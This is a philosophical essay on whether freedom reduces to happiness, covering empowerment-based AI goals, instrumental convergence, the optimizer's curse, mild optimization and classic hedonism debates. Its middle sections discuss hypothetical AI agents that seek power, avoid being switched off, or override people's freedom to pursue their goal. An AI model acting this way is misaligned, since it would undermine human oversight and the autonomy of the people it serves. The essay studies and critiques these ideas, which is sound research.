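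In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) argues that an AI could help people by increasing their empowerment, without learning exactly what they value. Health, wealth, knowledge and a long life are useful for almost any purpose, so people with very different aims should pursue many of the same things. He also thinks curiosity, social status and much of what people call fun serve empowerment.

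The argument depends on how much people care about the distant future. Suppose an outcome *t* steps ahead has weight β<sup>*t*</sup>. If β is 0.9, the first ten steps have 65 per cent of the total weight, but if β is 0.99, they have only about 10 per cent. Cannell claims that as β approaches 1, the best plan for almost any aim becomes the same as the best plan for gaining power.

The idea has some experimental support. Cannell describes a study by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques in which an artificial assistant increased another agent's choices without knowing that agent's goal. The assistant opened a door for the other agent and moved out of its way. But when the assistant planned only a short distance ahead, it blocked the entrance to a tunnel with a reward at the end, because the tunnel offered few choices. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends this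 approach to more complicated settings.

Someone who maximizes their options will never want to use them up. Suppose a person's savings grow by 5 per cent a year, and a holiday is worth whatever they spend on it. Waiting a year multiplies the holiday's present value by 1.05β, where β is the person's yearly discount factor. If β is 0.9, they should go now, but if it is 0.99, they should wait a year, and next year they should wait again. In that second case, their best plan exactly matches a plan to accumulate money, as Cannell's argument predicts, but they never go on holiday. If they knew they had only one year left, they would spend the money, but an AI that cared only about their options would still have no reason to help them spend it.

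Cannell accepts that empowerment favours saving over spending. He proposes combining empowerment with what an AI can learn about people's short-term preferences, which is why his title includes the word "almost". This design may be sensible, but it adds a second goal to make up for what the first leaves out.

A commenter on the post mentions an experiment in which an AI copilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When the designers gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment, the copilot tended to take over and hover, because landing would have reduced the pilot's options. Cannell replies that the game was too short to test his argument. If the craft could run out of fuel and the pilot had years of work to do on the ground, landing safely would keep more options open. This is a good reply to the spacecraft example, but it doesn't help with choices that do close off options, such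 as a protester's decision to be tied to a tree.

Another commenter proposes a rival strategy much like Yudkowsky's encryption box. The AI could put a person in front of a machine that scrambles every key they press and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. By pressing one of two keys a hundred times, the person could bring about 2<sup>100</sup> different futures, which gives them 100 bits of empowerment. But they would not know which sequence of keys led to a future they wanted.

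Cannell's post suggests fixing this by counting only the futures that a person could realistically reach. Some sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, but he argues that it shouldn't count as power because you have no practical way to work it out. On this measure, the scrambling machine gives people almost no control. The AI would have to understand how people plan, which makes the goal less simple, but it wouldn't need a list of things people like.

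Changing the person is harder to rule out. Charlie Steiner objects that an AI whose only goal was a person's power would have reason to turn them into someone who wanted only power. He compares this to rivers that all flow into the same ocean: "Being in the ocean means forgetting where you started." Cannell replies that a very capable AI could gain power for people more easily than it could make them better at gaining it, and that it would have to preserve their identity for the goal to make sense. He concedes that full optimization might eventually remove some human values, though not most.

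People also make mistakes, and having more options can make some of those mistakes more harmful to themselves and others. Many ordinary protections, such as a fence that keeps a small child away from the stairs, therefore work by removing options. A defender of empowerment can answer that a fall might kill the child, which would remove far more options than the fence does. The AI should judge this by its own understanding of stairs, not the child's.

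The same reasoning applies to adults. Suppose a care home resident understands the risks of rich food and wants to eat it anyway. An AI that maximized the resident's future options might forbid it, since a longer life would contain more choices. Maximizing freedom over a whole life can therefore require taking away a particular freedom now, whereas someone who values freedom would normally say the decision belongs to the resident.

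Control can also conflict with openness to change. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) describes a proof by David Abel that no agent can maximize both its empowerment and its plasticity, which measures how much the world can affect the agent. People often want friends, books and experiences to change them, so most would not want maximum empowerment if it left no room for this. However, the proof concerns maximum levels and doesn't show that a moderate gain in control must make someone less open.

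Even if empowerment explains why people have the values they do, those values may not reduce to it. One commenter distinguishes two reasons people might pursue fun. They may have learned that it makes them more powerful, or evolution may have given them a desire for it because it made their ancestors more powerful. Cannell mostly accepts the evolutionary explanation. If it is right, people now want fun for its own sake, and an AI that aimed only at power would pursue something different for them.

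### Known rivals and expected ones

Yudkowsky's encryption box is the most convincing of these rivals, because Schmidhuber gave a formula for the reward and anyone can check that the box would earn a lot of it. The scrambling machine is just as specific, but a better definition of control seems to rule it out. The case against curiosity rests on plausible sketches that nobody can score. Yudkowsky's case against complexity rests on an expectation, though noise is a definite rival under one definition of complexity.

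Arbital acknowledges that there is "no central demonstration that all these proposals must fail". It expects them to fail because of the counting argument about random strings, which may not apply to human values. Four failures add only a little support, since critics tend to write about proposals whose flaws they can see.

Some attempts to repair these simple goals work by adding other things people value: Schmidhuber's model includes external rewards, Looks gives extra weight to books and faces, and Cannell adds people's short-term preferences. Another repair, counting only the futures that people can realistically reach, makes the idea of control more accurate without adding another value. If repairs of this kind were enough, a simple goal might survive the search. But a more accurate measure of control would still give an AI no reason to let anyone spend their savings on a holiday.

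## Does the result depend on how powerful and how unrestricted the optimizer is?

The search step assumes an optimizer that has one goal, searches a vast range of strategies and picks the one that scores highest. No care home manager works like that, and perhaps no AI system ever will. A weaker or less single-minded optimizer might leave people free, as the happiness maximizer in the budget example did when stimulation was ineffective. Critics can therefore object that the test relies on an imaginary optimizer, and that in any realistic case pursuing happiness would also preserve freedom.

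### Means that survive a stronger search

A powerful optimizer would still use some familiar means. If it abandoned them all, the test would reject every reduction, true or false. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, defend themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, some things raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

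An agent can usually do more for its goal if it still exists and still has that goal. Knowledge helps it choose better plans, and matter and energy are useful for almost any project. Bostrom thinks even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use resources from the rest of the universe, for example to build computers to plan for the planet and defences to protect it.

The claim that electricity matters only because it makes people happy passes the test. A powerful happiness maximizer might stop using electricity for ovens and cinemas and use brain stimulation instead, but that needs electricity too, so the search may well find no better strategy that does without it. Even if it found one, few people would think that a world had lost anything just by using less electricity.

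Convergent means are not always useful, however. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Intelligence was useful to it only while it was looking for a rock. Similarly, money is useful only to an agent that has to buy things from others, so an optimizer that already controlled every factory could do without it. A broad means such as energy is therefore more likely to remain in the strategies the search finds than a particular form of energy.

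### Whose freedom is useful

Freedom looks like a convergent means, since a person who can act freely can pursue almost any goal better than one locked in a room. But this gives an agent a reason to want its own freedom, not other people's. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) gives the example of a chess computer whose only goal is to win, which gives it a reason to avoid being turned off during a game. A happiness maximizer would have the same reason to stay on, and the residents' freedom might get in the way, because free residents could switch it off.

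The maximizer might still give residents freedom if they knew things it didn't. Suppose a resident picks the more enjoyable of two activities 90 per cent of the time, and the manager only 60 per cent. A manager who cared only about happiness would let the resident choose. But a computer with the same goal that picked correctly 99 per cent of the time would make the choice itself, unless residents enjoyed choosing enough to make up the difference. This reason for giving people freedom gets weaker as the optimizer learns more about them.

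The optimizer might also need people's cooperation. A manager who depends on residents' fees has to offer them a life they will accept, but an optimizer that needs nothing from them does not. Bostrom makes a similar point about an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might treat people well while that produced the most digits, but it would stop once it predicted that destroying them would produce more.

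If each person is the optimizer and the target is their own happiness, freedom is much more useful, because it belongs to the agent doing the searching. But even then it may be useful only up to a point. Someone who wanted only happiness, and who trusted the electrode to keep working, could use their freedom once to have the electrode implanted and never need that freedom again.

Some researchers avoid the problem by making people's power the AI's target, as Cannell does. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) measures power by a person's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, instead of by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's formula. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops the idea for many people at once and combines their power using methods from social choice theory. Such methods are needed because one resident's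 power to play loud music at night can reduce another's power to sleep. Neither proposal relies on an AI discovering that human freedom serves some other goal.

Philosophers disagree about how much instrumental convergence predicts. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that the usefulness of power doesn't show how much of it an agent will seek. Most people sometimes pursue money, but few rob banks and almost nobody tries to rule the world, partly because most people don't find that appealing. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that something can help with one of an agent's final goals without helping with all of them together. For example, staying switched on helps a chess computer win, but if the computer also has the goal of obeying its owner, and the owner wants it off, staying on doesn't serve both goals.

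These are good objections to predictions about agents with many goals, but they matter less here because Yudkowsky's optimizer has only one final goal and no dislike of power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also finds that convergence has limited predictive value in general, since we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. He thinks convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which is the kind of agent the test involves.

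### Agents that don't rate every plan

A different objection is that real agents don't maximize anything over all possible plans. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, notes that maximizing this way would take an impossible amount of computation. She describes a range of systems that keep a room at 68 degrees, from an ordinary thermostat to a system that takes every opportunity to control the temperature, including upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire.

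Grace thinks that many useful systems could stay near the thermostat's end. A robot might tidy a house by following a huge number of rules, such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". It would reliably tidy the house, but we shouldn't expect it to discover strange new ways of doing so, because it doesn't search for them. She also observes that employers often prefer people who follow rules to people who advance the company's interests in unexpected ways.

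A sensible agent would also have a reason to avoid rating every plan, even if it could. Suppose a manager knows one plan worth 3 points and also rates some unfamiliar plans that are actually worth nothing. The ratings of the unfamiliar plans contain random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. With 10 unfamiliar plans, the chance that at least one is rated above 3 is about 1 per cent. With 100 it is 13 per cent, and with 1,000 it is 74 per cent. The more plans the manager rates, the more likely the top-rated plan is to be a mistake, an effect statisticians call the optimizer's curse.

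A manager who understood this would stop trusting the highest rating. This is easier for a manager who wants the residents to be happy than for one who wants a high score from an inspector, because a manager who cares about the residents has reason to avoid plans that merely look good. The other would welcome a plan that fooled the inspector. Some AI researchers conclude that many stories of disastrous optimization depend on a strange design in which the agent cares about an evaluation instead of the thing being evaluated.

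Others reply that changing the design only moves the problem. Developers who try to make an AI care directly about happiness may give it a slightly wrong idea of happiness. It will then pursue the wrong thing, and the results may be just as bad even though it isn't trying to fool anyone.

The objection matters less for the test than it first seems because, by assumption, the electrode really does make the residents happier rather than fooling the manager into thinking so. A manager who cared only about happiness would choose it from a list of five options, without having to rate a million, and C only has to beat freedom, not every other possible strategy. If the manager never seriously considers electrodes because controlling people in this way is repugnant, that suggests the manager cares about something besides happiness.

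The objection does show that the test is a poor way to predict what a particular AI will do. An AI trained to run a care home might learn habits from good managers and leave the residents free without asking whether that was best for their happiness. Trained systems sometimes find unwanted shortcuts, but some find them much less often than others. If an AI left people free out of habit, its behavior would not be evidence that freedom's value reduces to happiness either, because the AI would never have compared freedom with the alternatives.

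### Typical faces and the highest-scoring face

Grace also disputes Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. In one of his examples, an AI whose goal leaves out boredom repeats a single perfect moment forever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look normal, yet image models don't leave out noses. She shows eight generated faces, not selected for quality, and all are convincing. Someone listing human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but a system that learns from many examples makes smaller errors, spread over many details.

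She suggests that an AI could learn human values as well as image models have learned faces. If so, it might value satisfaction slightly more than joy, or have a slightly unusual idea of justice. She can't think of any difference that small that would be catastrophic.

Critics answered that the generators Grace had in mind turn random numbers into pictures that resemble the photographs they learned from, and don't search for the most face-like image possible. In training, a second model, the discriminator, classifies each picture as real or generated. The critics said that a proper test of the analogy would search for the image that such a model scores highest. Researchers who have searched for images that maximize an image-recognition model's response have often found strange patterns that no person would take for a photograph. Learning what faces usually look like is easier than learning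 a score that stays reliable when an optimizer searches for its maximum.

Defenders of the analogy replied that nobody makes pictures of faces this way. If a generator receives the most typical random input, it produces an ordinary face. An AI could choose plans in a similar way, by generating plans like the ones people make and keeping a good one. Suppose one in a billion of its plans would put electrodes in the residents' brains. If it generated 100 plans and took the best, the chance that it would even consider electrodes would be one in ten million.

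Keeping an AI close to what people already do may be a good way to make it safe, but such an AI will rarely find anything much better, and some excellent plans look strange at first. People recognize faces almost perfectly, so they can easily correct a model's mistakes about faces, but they can misjudge whether a plan would lead to a good world.

The critics are right about maximizing. Grace's argument still works against anyone who assumes that every capable AI must be a maximizer, but it doesn't help someone who reduces freedom to happiness. A system that learned to run care homes by copying existing ones would copy their residents' freedom too, whether people had provided it as a means to happiness or because they valued it for itself. Only a search that is allowed to give up freedom can distinguish these explanations.

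### When the slightly wrong values are human

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks in *An even deeper atheism* whether the argument about slightly wrong values also applies to people. The argument rests on extremal Goodhart, the idea that two similar sets of values may disagree sharply about the outcomes of extreme optimization. The best possible outcome under one set may then be no better, judged by the other, than a random arrangement of matter.

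Carlsmith notes that this argument applies to people as well as AI, since people also have slightly different values and settle conflicts among those values in ways that depend on where they started. He borrows Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area, which share a long stretch of track and then end far apart. Most moral theories agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, but taken to their extremes, one might recommend filling the universe with pleasure, while another, concerned only with preventing suffering, might recommend an empty universe.

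Some of Yudkowsky's examples of ruined futures have human supporters. Carlsmith has friends who would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life of excellent experiences inside a machine. Even two people who both wanted to maximize pleasure might define it slightly differently, and each might consider the other's ideal universe nearly worthless. The argument can also apply to one person over time, since reading a book or falling in love may change what they value. Taken to its limit, it would mean you could trust nobody with the future except yourself, exactly as you are now.

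Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. Carlsmith expects that a great many people would create a good future if they had complete control of it. He thinks nobody has yet defended the convenient reply that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. If slightly different human values can produce futures that are good by one another's standards, we need to know why, and whether the same might be true of some AI systems.

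A small difference in values can lead to a completely different outcome without much loss. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla each have 100 units of resources to divide between pleasure, *p*, and friendship, *q*. Ann values the result at 0.51*p* + 0.49*q*, Ben at 0.49*p* + 0.51*q*, and Carla at √(*pq*), so for Carla neither is worth anything without the other.

| Pleasure and friendship | Value to Ann | Value to Ben | Value to Carla |
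|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 55 and 45 | 50.1 | 49.9 | 49.7 |
| 100 and 0 | 51 | 49 | 0 |

Ann, Ben and Carla would hardly ever disagree in ordinary life. If Ann had complete control, she would choose pleasure alone. Ben would choose friendship alone, but under Ann's choice he would lose only about 4 per cent of the most he could get, while Carla would lose everything. The damage depends less on how closely people agree about ordinary cases than on whether the optimizer removes something that one of them considers indispensable.

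This affects how we should read the verdict step. Someone might value nothing but happiness and still reject Arbital's brains set to maximum happiness, because the optimizer's definition of happiness differs slightly from their own. Perhaps the optimizer counts only pleasant sensations, while they think happiness includes being satisfied with life. The more extreme the optimization, the more such a difference can matter. A moderate C, such as a mood-lifting drug whose effects everyone would recognize as happiness, gives a clearer result.

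Carlsmith argues that people have never all shared the same values, but they live together partly because laws, incentives and other people's power prevent anyone from imposing their ideal world on everyone else. He thinks some of what people call the problem of AI values is really about the balance of power. But he warns against assuming that many competing AI systems would be safe. If one wanted only staples and another only thumbtacks, a balance of power between them would do little for people.

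A reader of the essay objects in a comment that if adding powerful beings with different values always made a person worse off, population growth would too, since it reduces each person's share of power. Yet it is hard to believe that most people would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion. This is a good reason to reject the most general form of the argument. But other people also trade, cooperate and invent things, which an optimizer with complete control would not need to do.

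### Stopping at good enough

Perhaps an optimizer could avoid extreme outcomes by satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough. In the last row of the first budget example, the maximizer bought only 0.01 units of freedom and reached a happiness of 40.1. A satisficer with the same budget would accept a range of outcomes:

| Happiness required | Acceptable amounts of freedom |
|---|---|
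| 4 | 0 to 4 |
| 20 | 0 to 2.3 |
| 40 | 0 to 0.04 |

If the optimizer requires a happiness of only 4, it will accept any division of the budget, so the residents may be completely free or not free at all, depending on which plan it considers first. As it requires more happiness, the freest options stop being good enough. An option with no freedom is acceptable in every row, so an adequate strategy for happiness need not be good in any other way. One adequate plan might even be to build a maximizer and have it pursue happiness instead.

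A limited goal doesn't guarantee limited effort either. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips and maximizes its chance of having done so. After making them, it could recount them, then build better equipment to check its count. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if the agent loses nothing it cares about by checking, it has no reason to stop. Similarly, an AI that wanted to be as sure as possible that residents reached a happiness of 4 might take away their freedom to prevent them from making a mistake, even though they would almost certainly have reached 4 without its help.

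Mild optimization refers to methods that limit both what a system's goal is and how hard the system pushes toward it. In one method, quantilization, the system picks at random from the best few per cent of ordinary options. If one in a million ordinary plans involves electrodes and the system picks from the top 1 per cent, it will choose electrodes at most once in 10,000 times. This protects people only if most ordinary plans are acceptable and someone can specify what counts as ordinary. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* likewise proposes soft maximization, which generally means choosing better options more often without always choosing the best.

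The philosopher Sven Neth proposes another approach, which he calls chill optimization, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*). He starts from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of a target that leaves out some of what matters, and examines when maximizing a proxy eventually makes things worse. He doesn't argue that using a proxy is always harmful.

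As the website example showed, a maximizer in this model can leave people better or worse off, depending on where it starts. Neth therefore thinks Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for certain loss is too weak to guarantee harm in practice. He also thinks it is too strong, because it rules out any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and a maximizer can clearly do harm even with such a limit.

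Neth replaces it with a condition called Actual Balance. Some feature missing from the target must be above its minimum now, and every possible world where that feature is at its minimum must be worse than the present one. If the maximizer settles into a state where every feature missing from its target is at its minimum, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts, that state must be worse than the starting point. This argument requires only a ranking of possible worlds, not an exact measure of how good each one is.

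If the missing feature is freedom, Actual Balance means that no possible amount of happiness could make up for losing all freedom. Someone who thinks that only happiness matters will deny this, so the theorem can't settle the dispute with them. Someone who values freedom for itself might deny it too, if they think a large enough gain in happiness would outweigh the loss. The condition is therefore stronger than the verdict step needs. That step needs only one case where people are happier but worse off.

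Chill optimization means pursuing the best available target until things start to get worse, then stopping and looking for a better target. Neth thinks this could work for public policy and perhaps for AI, but he points out that people have to notice when things are getting worse, which is hard if the harm is delayed or difficult to measure. They also have to work out whether the optimizer caused the harm and be able to switch the optimizer off.

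A person who thinks that only happiness matters could use this method when a measure of happiness, such as a questionnaire, stopped being reliable. But they could never have a reason to stop because people who were really becoming happier were losing too much freedom, since on their view a loss of freedom matters only if it reduces happiness. Suppose the managers of a care home were sure that the residents' happiness was still rising and would last. If they still wanted to stop because the residents had lost control of their lives, they would be treating freedom as more than a means to the residents' happiness.

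## If a happiness maximizer would give up freedom, must we value freedom for itself?

We don't necessarily have to value freedom for itself just because a happiness maximizer would give it up. Suppose a search has found a strategy C that makes the residents of a care home happier but takes away their control over their own day. To conclude that freedom matters for itself, we must also judge that the residents' lives are worse under C and show that the loss of freedom is what makes them worse.

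Philosophers argued about both steps long before anyone imagined a powerful optimizer. They usually discussed pleasure, but the hedonists among them thought happiness consisted of pleasure and the absence of pain, so the arguments also apply to happiness.

### Plato's oyster

In Plato's *Philebus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Socrates asks Protarchus whether he would accept a whole life of the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says he would, and that he would need nothing else. Socrates then describes that life with everything else taken away. Without memory, Protarchus could not recall ever having enjoyed himself. Without true opinion, he could not think he was enjoying himself now, and without the power to calculate, he could not look forward to future enjoyment. Socrates calls this the life of an oyster, and Protarchus admits that the argument has left him speechless.

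The oyster closely resembles Arbital's brains set to maximum happiness, but Socrates doesn't arrive at it by searching for the best way to get pleasure. He assumes that an oyster's life contains the greatest pleasure and asks whether that life is worth choosing.

Socrates relies on a premise Protarchus accepts, that the good must be sufficient. If pleasure is the good, adding thought to a life that already has the greatest pleasure can't improve it. But Protarchus believes everyone would prefer a life with both, so pleasure is not the good.

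A hedonist can object that people enjoy their memories and hopes, so a life with memory may contain more pleasure than the oyster's, and Protarchus may prefer it for that reason. To answer this, we must imagine an oyster whose pleasure is intense enough to make up for the difference. That is hard to imagine properly, so the verdict becomes less certain.

Socrates next offers the opposite life, with wisdom, knowledge and perfect memory but no pleasure or pain. Protarchus refuses that too. If thought without pleasure is worth nothing, his refusal to live as an oyster doesn't show that thought is good by itself, because it may be good only when combined with pleasure.

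### Mill's wider happiness

Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), argues that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. His evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, so he has to explain why people also seem to desire virtue and money for their own sake.

Mill admits that people want some things, such as money and virtue, for themselves. Money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and people first want it for what it buys. But they come to associate it so strongly with those things that many want the money itself, and go on wanting more as they lose interest in spending it. He says that money has then become part of their happiness, and that virtue can become part of it in the same way.

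A defender of the reduction could reply that freedom is part of people's happiness if they love it for its own sake. A happiness maximizer that took it away would then destroy some of the happiness it was trying to produce.

Whether the reply works depends on what "part" means. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore objects that if happiness is pleasure and the absence of pain, coins can't be part of it, because coins are not feelings. The pleasure of owning coins can be part of happiness, and Mill sometimes seems to mean this. He writes that people who desire virtue for its own sake do so because awareness of having it is pleasant, or awareness of lacking it is painful. But a false belief that one is virtuous could be just as pleasant. Likewise, a happiness maximizer could leave the residents feeling free while the staff secretly made every decision. On this reading,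 the reduction is still a definite claim, and the search can still find a C.

If freedom itself is part of happiness, the maximizer can't replace it with a feeling, but the claim that we value only happiness then rules out almost nothing. Suppose one home has 8 units of pleasure and 2 of freedom, and another has 10 of pleasure and none of freedom. Preferring the first home seems to be a counterexample to hedonism. But a defender can redefine happiness as pleasure plus twice the amount of freedom, which makes the first home happier, by 12 to 10. With suitable weights and a few more ingredients, such a redefinition would accommodate almost any preference. One commenter on Yudkowsky's *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* openly redefined happiness this way, proposing that we call a person's final reason for acting "happiness" by convention, whatever the reason is.

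Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, distinguishes a reduction from a new label by asking what makes each good thing good. A hedonist thinks the pleasure of drinking coffee and the pleasure of completing a proof are both good because they are pleasures. Someone who also values knowledge could invent a single category, "pleasure or knowledge", but the knowledge in it would still be good because it was knowledge. Similarly, if freedom counts toward happiness because it is freedom, and not because it feels good, then "happiness" is just a name for a list of separate goods.

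Mill also widened hedonism to rank pleasures by quality as well as quantity. Skelton (2019), in *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development*, compares an ordinary human life, rich in achievement, understanding and close relationships, with the life of a very simple creature that feels only bodily pleasures but lives so long that its total pleasure is greater. Jeremy Bentham, who ignored quality, would have to call the creature's life better, but Mill could prefer the human life because its pleasures are of higher quality.

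Sidgwick and Moore, who disagreed about hedonism itself, agreed that Mill had abandoned it. If less pleasure can be better than more, something besides pleasantness must make it better. Mill could still answer Heathwood's question as a hedonist, by saying that every pleasure, high or low, is good because it is a pleasure. But this doesn't help with the search, because an optimizer that counted only the amount of pleasure would still choose the creature's life.

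### Sidgwick's defence of happiness alone

Sidgwick kept to the narrow definition, so his version of hedonism is a better target for the test. In *Methods of Ethics*, he first describes the opposing view fairly, imagining a man who prefers freedom and poverty to a life of luxurious servitude. The man objects to living under another person's will, and he doesn't expect the pleasant feeling of being free to outweigh the comforts he gives up.

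Sidgwick also explains how we can tell that the man cares about more than feelings. If someone later persuaded him that his freedom had been an illusion, he would think his choice was a mistake. If he had been choosing only between feelings, this discovery could not have made his choice less reasonable, because it would not change what he had felt.

This is a good description of someone who values freedom for itself. Sidgwick accepts that people have such preferences but gives two arguments that they would not keep them after reflection.

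In the first, Sidgwick asks readers to consider "in a cool hour" whether a relation, such as knowing a truth or being free, is desirable by itself, apart from the feelings that accompany it. He finds that he can justify the importance of these things only by the happiness they bring to beings who can feel.

The second argument appeals to common sense. Sidgwick thinks that people praise beauty, knowledge and other ideals roughly in proportion to the pleasure these produce. For example, people are most impressed by knowledge when it proves useful, and both sides in the dispute over experiments on live animals argued mainly about usefulness. People may admire virtue for its own sake, but Sidgwick expects them to agree that happiness should set the limit if the pursuit of virtue becomes fanatical and makes everyone miserable. He also calls it paradoxical to suppose that people would still think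 freedom desirable if they were certain that it did nothing for the general happiness.

Sidgwick expects that if freedom did nothing for happiness, people would be indifferent between two care homes that differed only in freedom, since their residents would be equally happy. He gives no evidence for this beyond the air of paradox. His other examples don't support it, because someone who valued both virtue and happiness would also want to stop pursuing virtue before it made everyone miserable.

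### Moore's reply

Much of *Hedonism* is a reply to Sidgwick, who had taught Moore at Cambridge. Moore grants, for the sake of argument, that common sense praises things in proportion to the pleasure they produce. This would make pleasure a good guide to what is best, but it would not show that pleasure is the only good, because the greatest amounts of pleasure might go together with the greatest amounts of other goods "under actual conditions".

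Suppose pleasure and freedom rise together in three ordinary care homes, and a fourth uses electrodes to produce pleasure. One observer counts each unit of pleasure as worth 2 and ignores freedom. Another counts each unit of pleasure or freedom as worth 1.

| Home | Pleasure | Freedom | Value if only pleasure counts | Value if both count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Relaxed | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
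| Very relaxed | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Electrodes | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

Both observers give the three ordinary homes the same praise, in exact proportion to pleasure. They disagree only about the fourth, which the first observer ranks highest and the second ranks level with the relaxed home. Sidgwick's survey of common sense covers only homes like the first three.

Moore also doubts that Sidgwick has established the proportion. The examples suggest at most that people don't call a thing good unless it brings more pleasure than pain, which is a much weaker claim.

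Moore then imagines a case outside ordinary conditions, in which the refined pleasures, such as the enjoyment of beauty, are the best means of reaching a heaven that contains none of them. Its inhabitants would neither contemplate beauty nor feel personal affection, but they would get the greatest possible pleasure from "perpetual indulgence in bestiality". If this heaven were attainable, Sidgwick would have to say that humanity should devote all its efforts to reaching it. Moore finds this conclusion both paradoxical and false.

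Moore's argument has almost the same structure as Yudkowsky's test. But Moore never asks whether the heaven is possible, because he is arguing about what would be good, not what an optimizer would do.

Sidgwick had already given a reason to distrust our reaction to cases like this. When people hear "pleasure", they think of its coarser kinds, which they have learned from experience to associate with later pain or the loss of better pleasures. Moore's heaven provokes this reaction. Moore also thought that some sexual pleasures were positively bad, which many readers today would not accept. A heaven of calm contentment would be a fairer test.

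Moore gives a less provocative example in *Intrinsic Value*, a chapter of his *Ethics* (1912). He compares a world that contains only pleasure with one that also contains knowledge, love, the enjoyment of beauty and moral qualities. A hedonist must say that the worlds are equally good if they contain equal pleasure, and that the first is better if it has even slightly more. A hedonist must also say that a drunkard's delight in smashing crockery is worth as much as a full appreciation of *King Lear* if the two are equally pleasant. Heathwood describes a similar comparison by W. D. Ross, between a universe of virtuous people and an equally pleasant universe of vicious ones.

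Moore's worlds differ in too many ways to test freedom in particular, but Yudkowsky gives a more precise example. He cares whether people reach an outcome by their own efforts or because a hidden "puppet master" arranged it, even if they would never find out. If everyone's experiences are the same in both cases, only their freedom differs.

### Judging a thing in isolation

Moore thought the only safe way to find out how much value a thing has in itself was to imagine it existing entirely alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) describes this method of isolation as asking whether a universe that contained only that thing would be good. To test pleasure, Moore imagined people who were conscious of pleasure and nothing else, not even of being conscious. He thought nobody could find this very desirable, however much pleasure there was.

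Isolation ignores causes, while the search for a better strategy depends on them. What an optimizer would do depends on how brains work and what technology can achieve, so if nobody could ever be happy without freedom, the search would find no C. We could still ask whether happiness would be worth having alone. Similarly, we can ask what a diamond would be worth without its ring even if we had no way to remove it. Moore insists that what the end is and whether we can get it by itself are different questions.

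Isolation can therefore test reductions that survive every search, but the cases it uses are harder to imagine. We can describe a care home with electrodes in some detail and argue about what living there would be like, but nobody has experienced a universe that contains only pleasure. Freedom is even harder to isolate, because somebody has to be free and have something to choose between. The earlier comparison between two equally happy homes is a more practical test of freedom.

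Moore complains that Sidgwick used the method of isolation on only one side of the comparison. Sidgwick considered knowledge and the contemplation of beauty without pleasure, found nothing desirable in them, and concluded that all the value lay in the pleasure. He never asked what the pleasure would be worth without them. Protarchus considered each side without the other and rejected both.

### Wholes that need both parts

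Two things can each be worth little alone and a great deal together. Moore gives an example in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*. A beautiful object that nobody sees and consciousness by itself each have little or no value, but being conscious of a beautiful object is very valuable. Moore calls a whole organic if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts.

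The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes the total value as *a* + *b* + *c*, where *a* and *b* are the values of the parts and *c* is the value added by combining them. If being conscious is worth 1, an unseen painting is worth 0, and the combination adds 8, then seeing the painting is worth 9.

Moore distinguishes a part from a means. Penicillin is a means to a sister's recovery, and if the laws of nature allowed her to recover just as well without it, nothing of value would be lost. A part is different because the whole can't exist without it under any laws of nature. If what matters is happily living a life of one's own choosing, no drug can replace freedom, because a happy life that someone else chose is not the same thing. Freedom would be a necessary part of what matters, but it might still have no value by itself.

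Four views about freedom and happiness illustrate the difference. The numbers are only examples, and "freedom only" describes people who are free but feel neither pleasure nor pain.

| View | Neither | Freedom only | Happiness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only happiness counts | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Freedom and happiness are separate goods | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Happiness counts, and freedom makes it worth more | 0 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
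| Only the combination counts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Someone who thinks that happy people are better off free must reject the first view, but could hold any of the other three. Freedom has value by itself only on the second view. To find out whether someone holds that view, we have to ask whether free people who feel nothing are better off than unfree people who feel nothing. According to Moore, Sidgwick saw that freedom is worthless without happiness and wrongly inferred that only happiness counts. The inference fails because freedom is also worthless without happiness on the third and fourth views.

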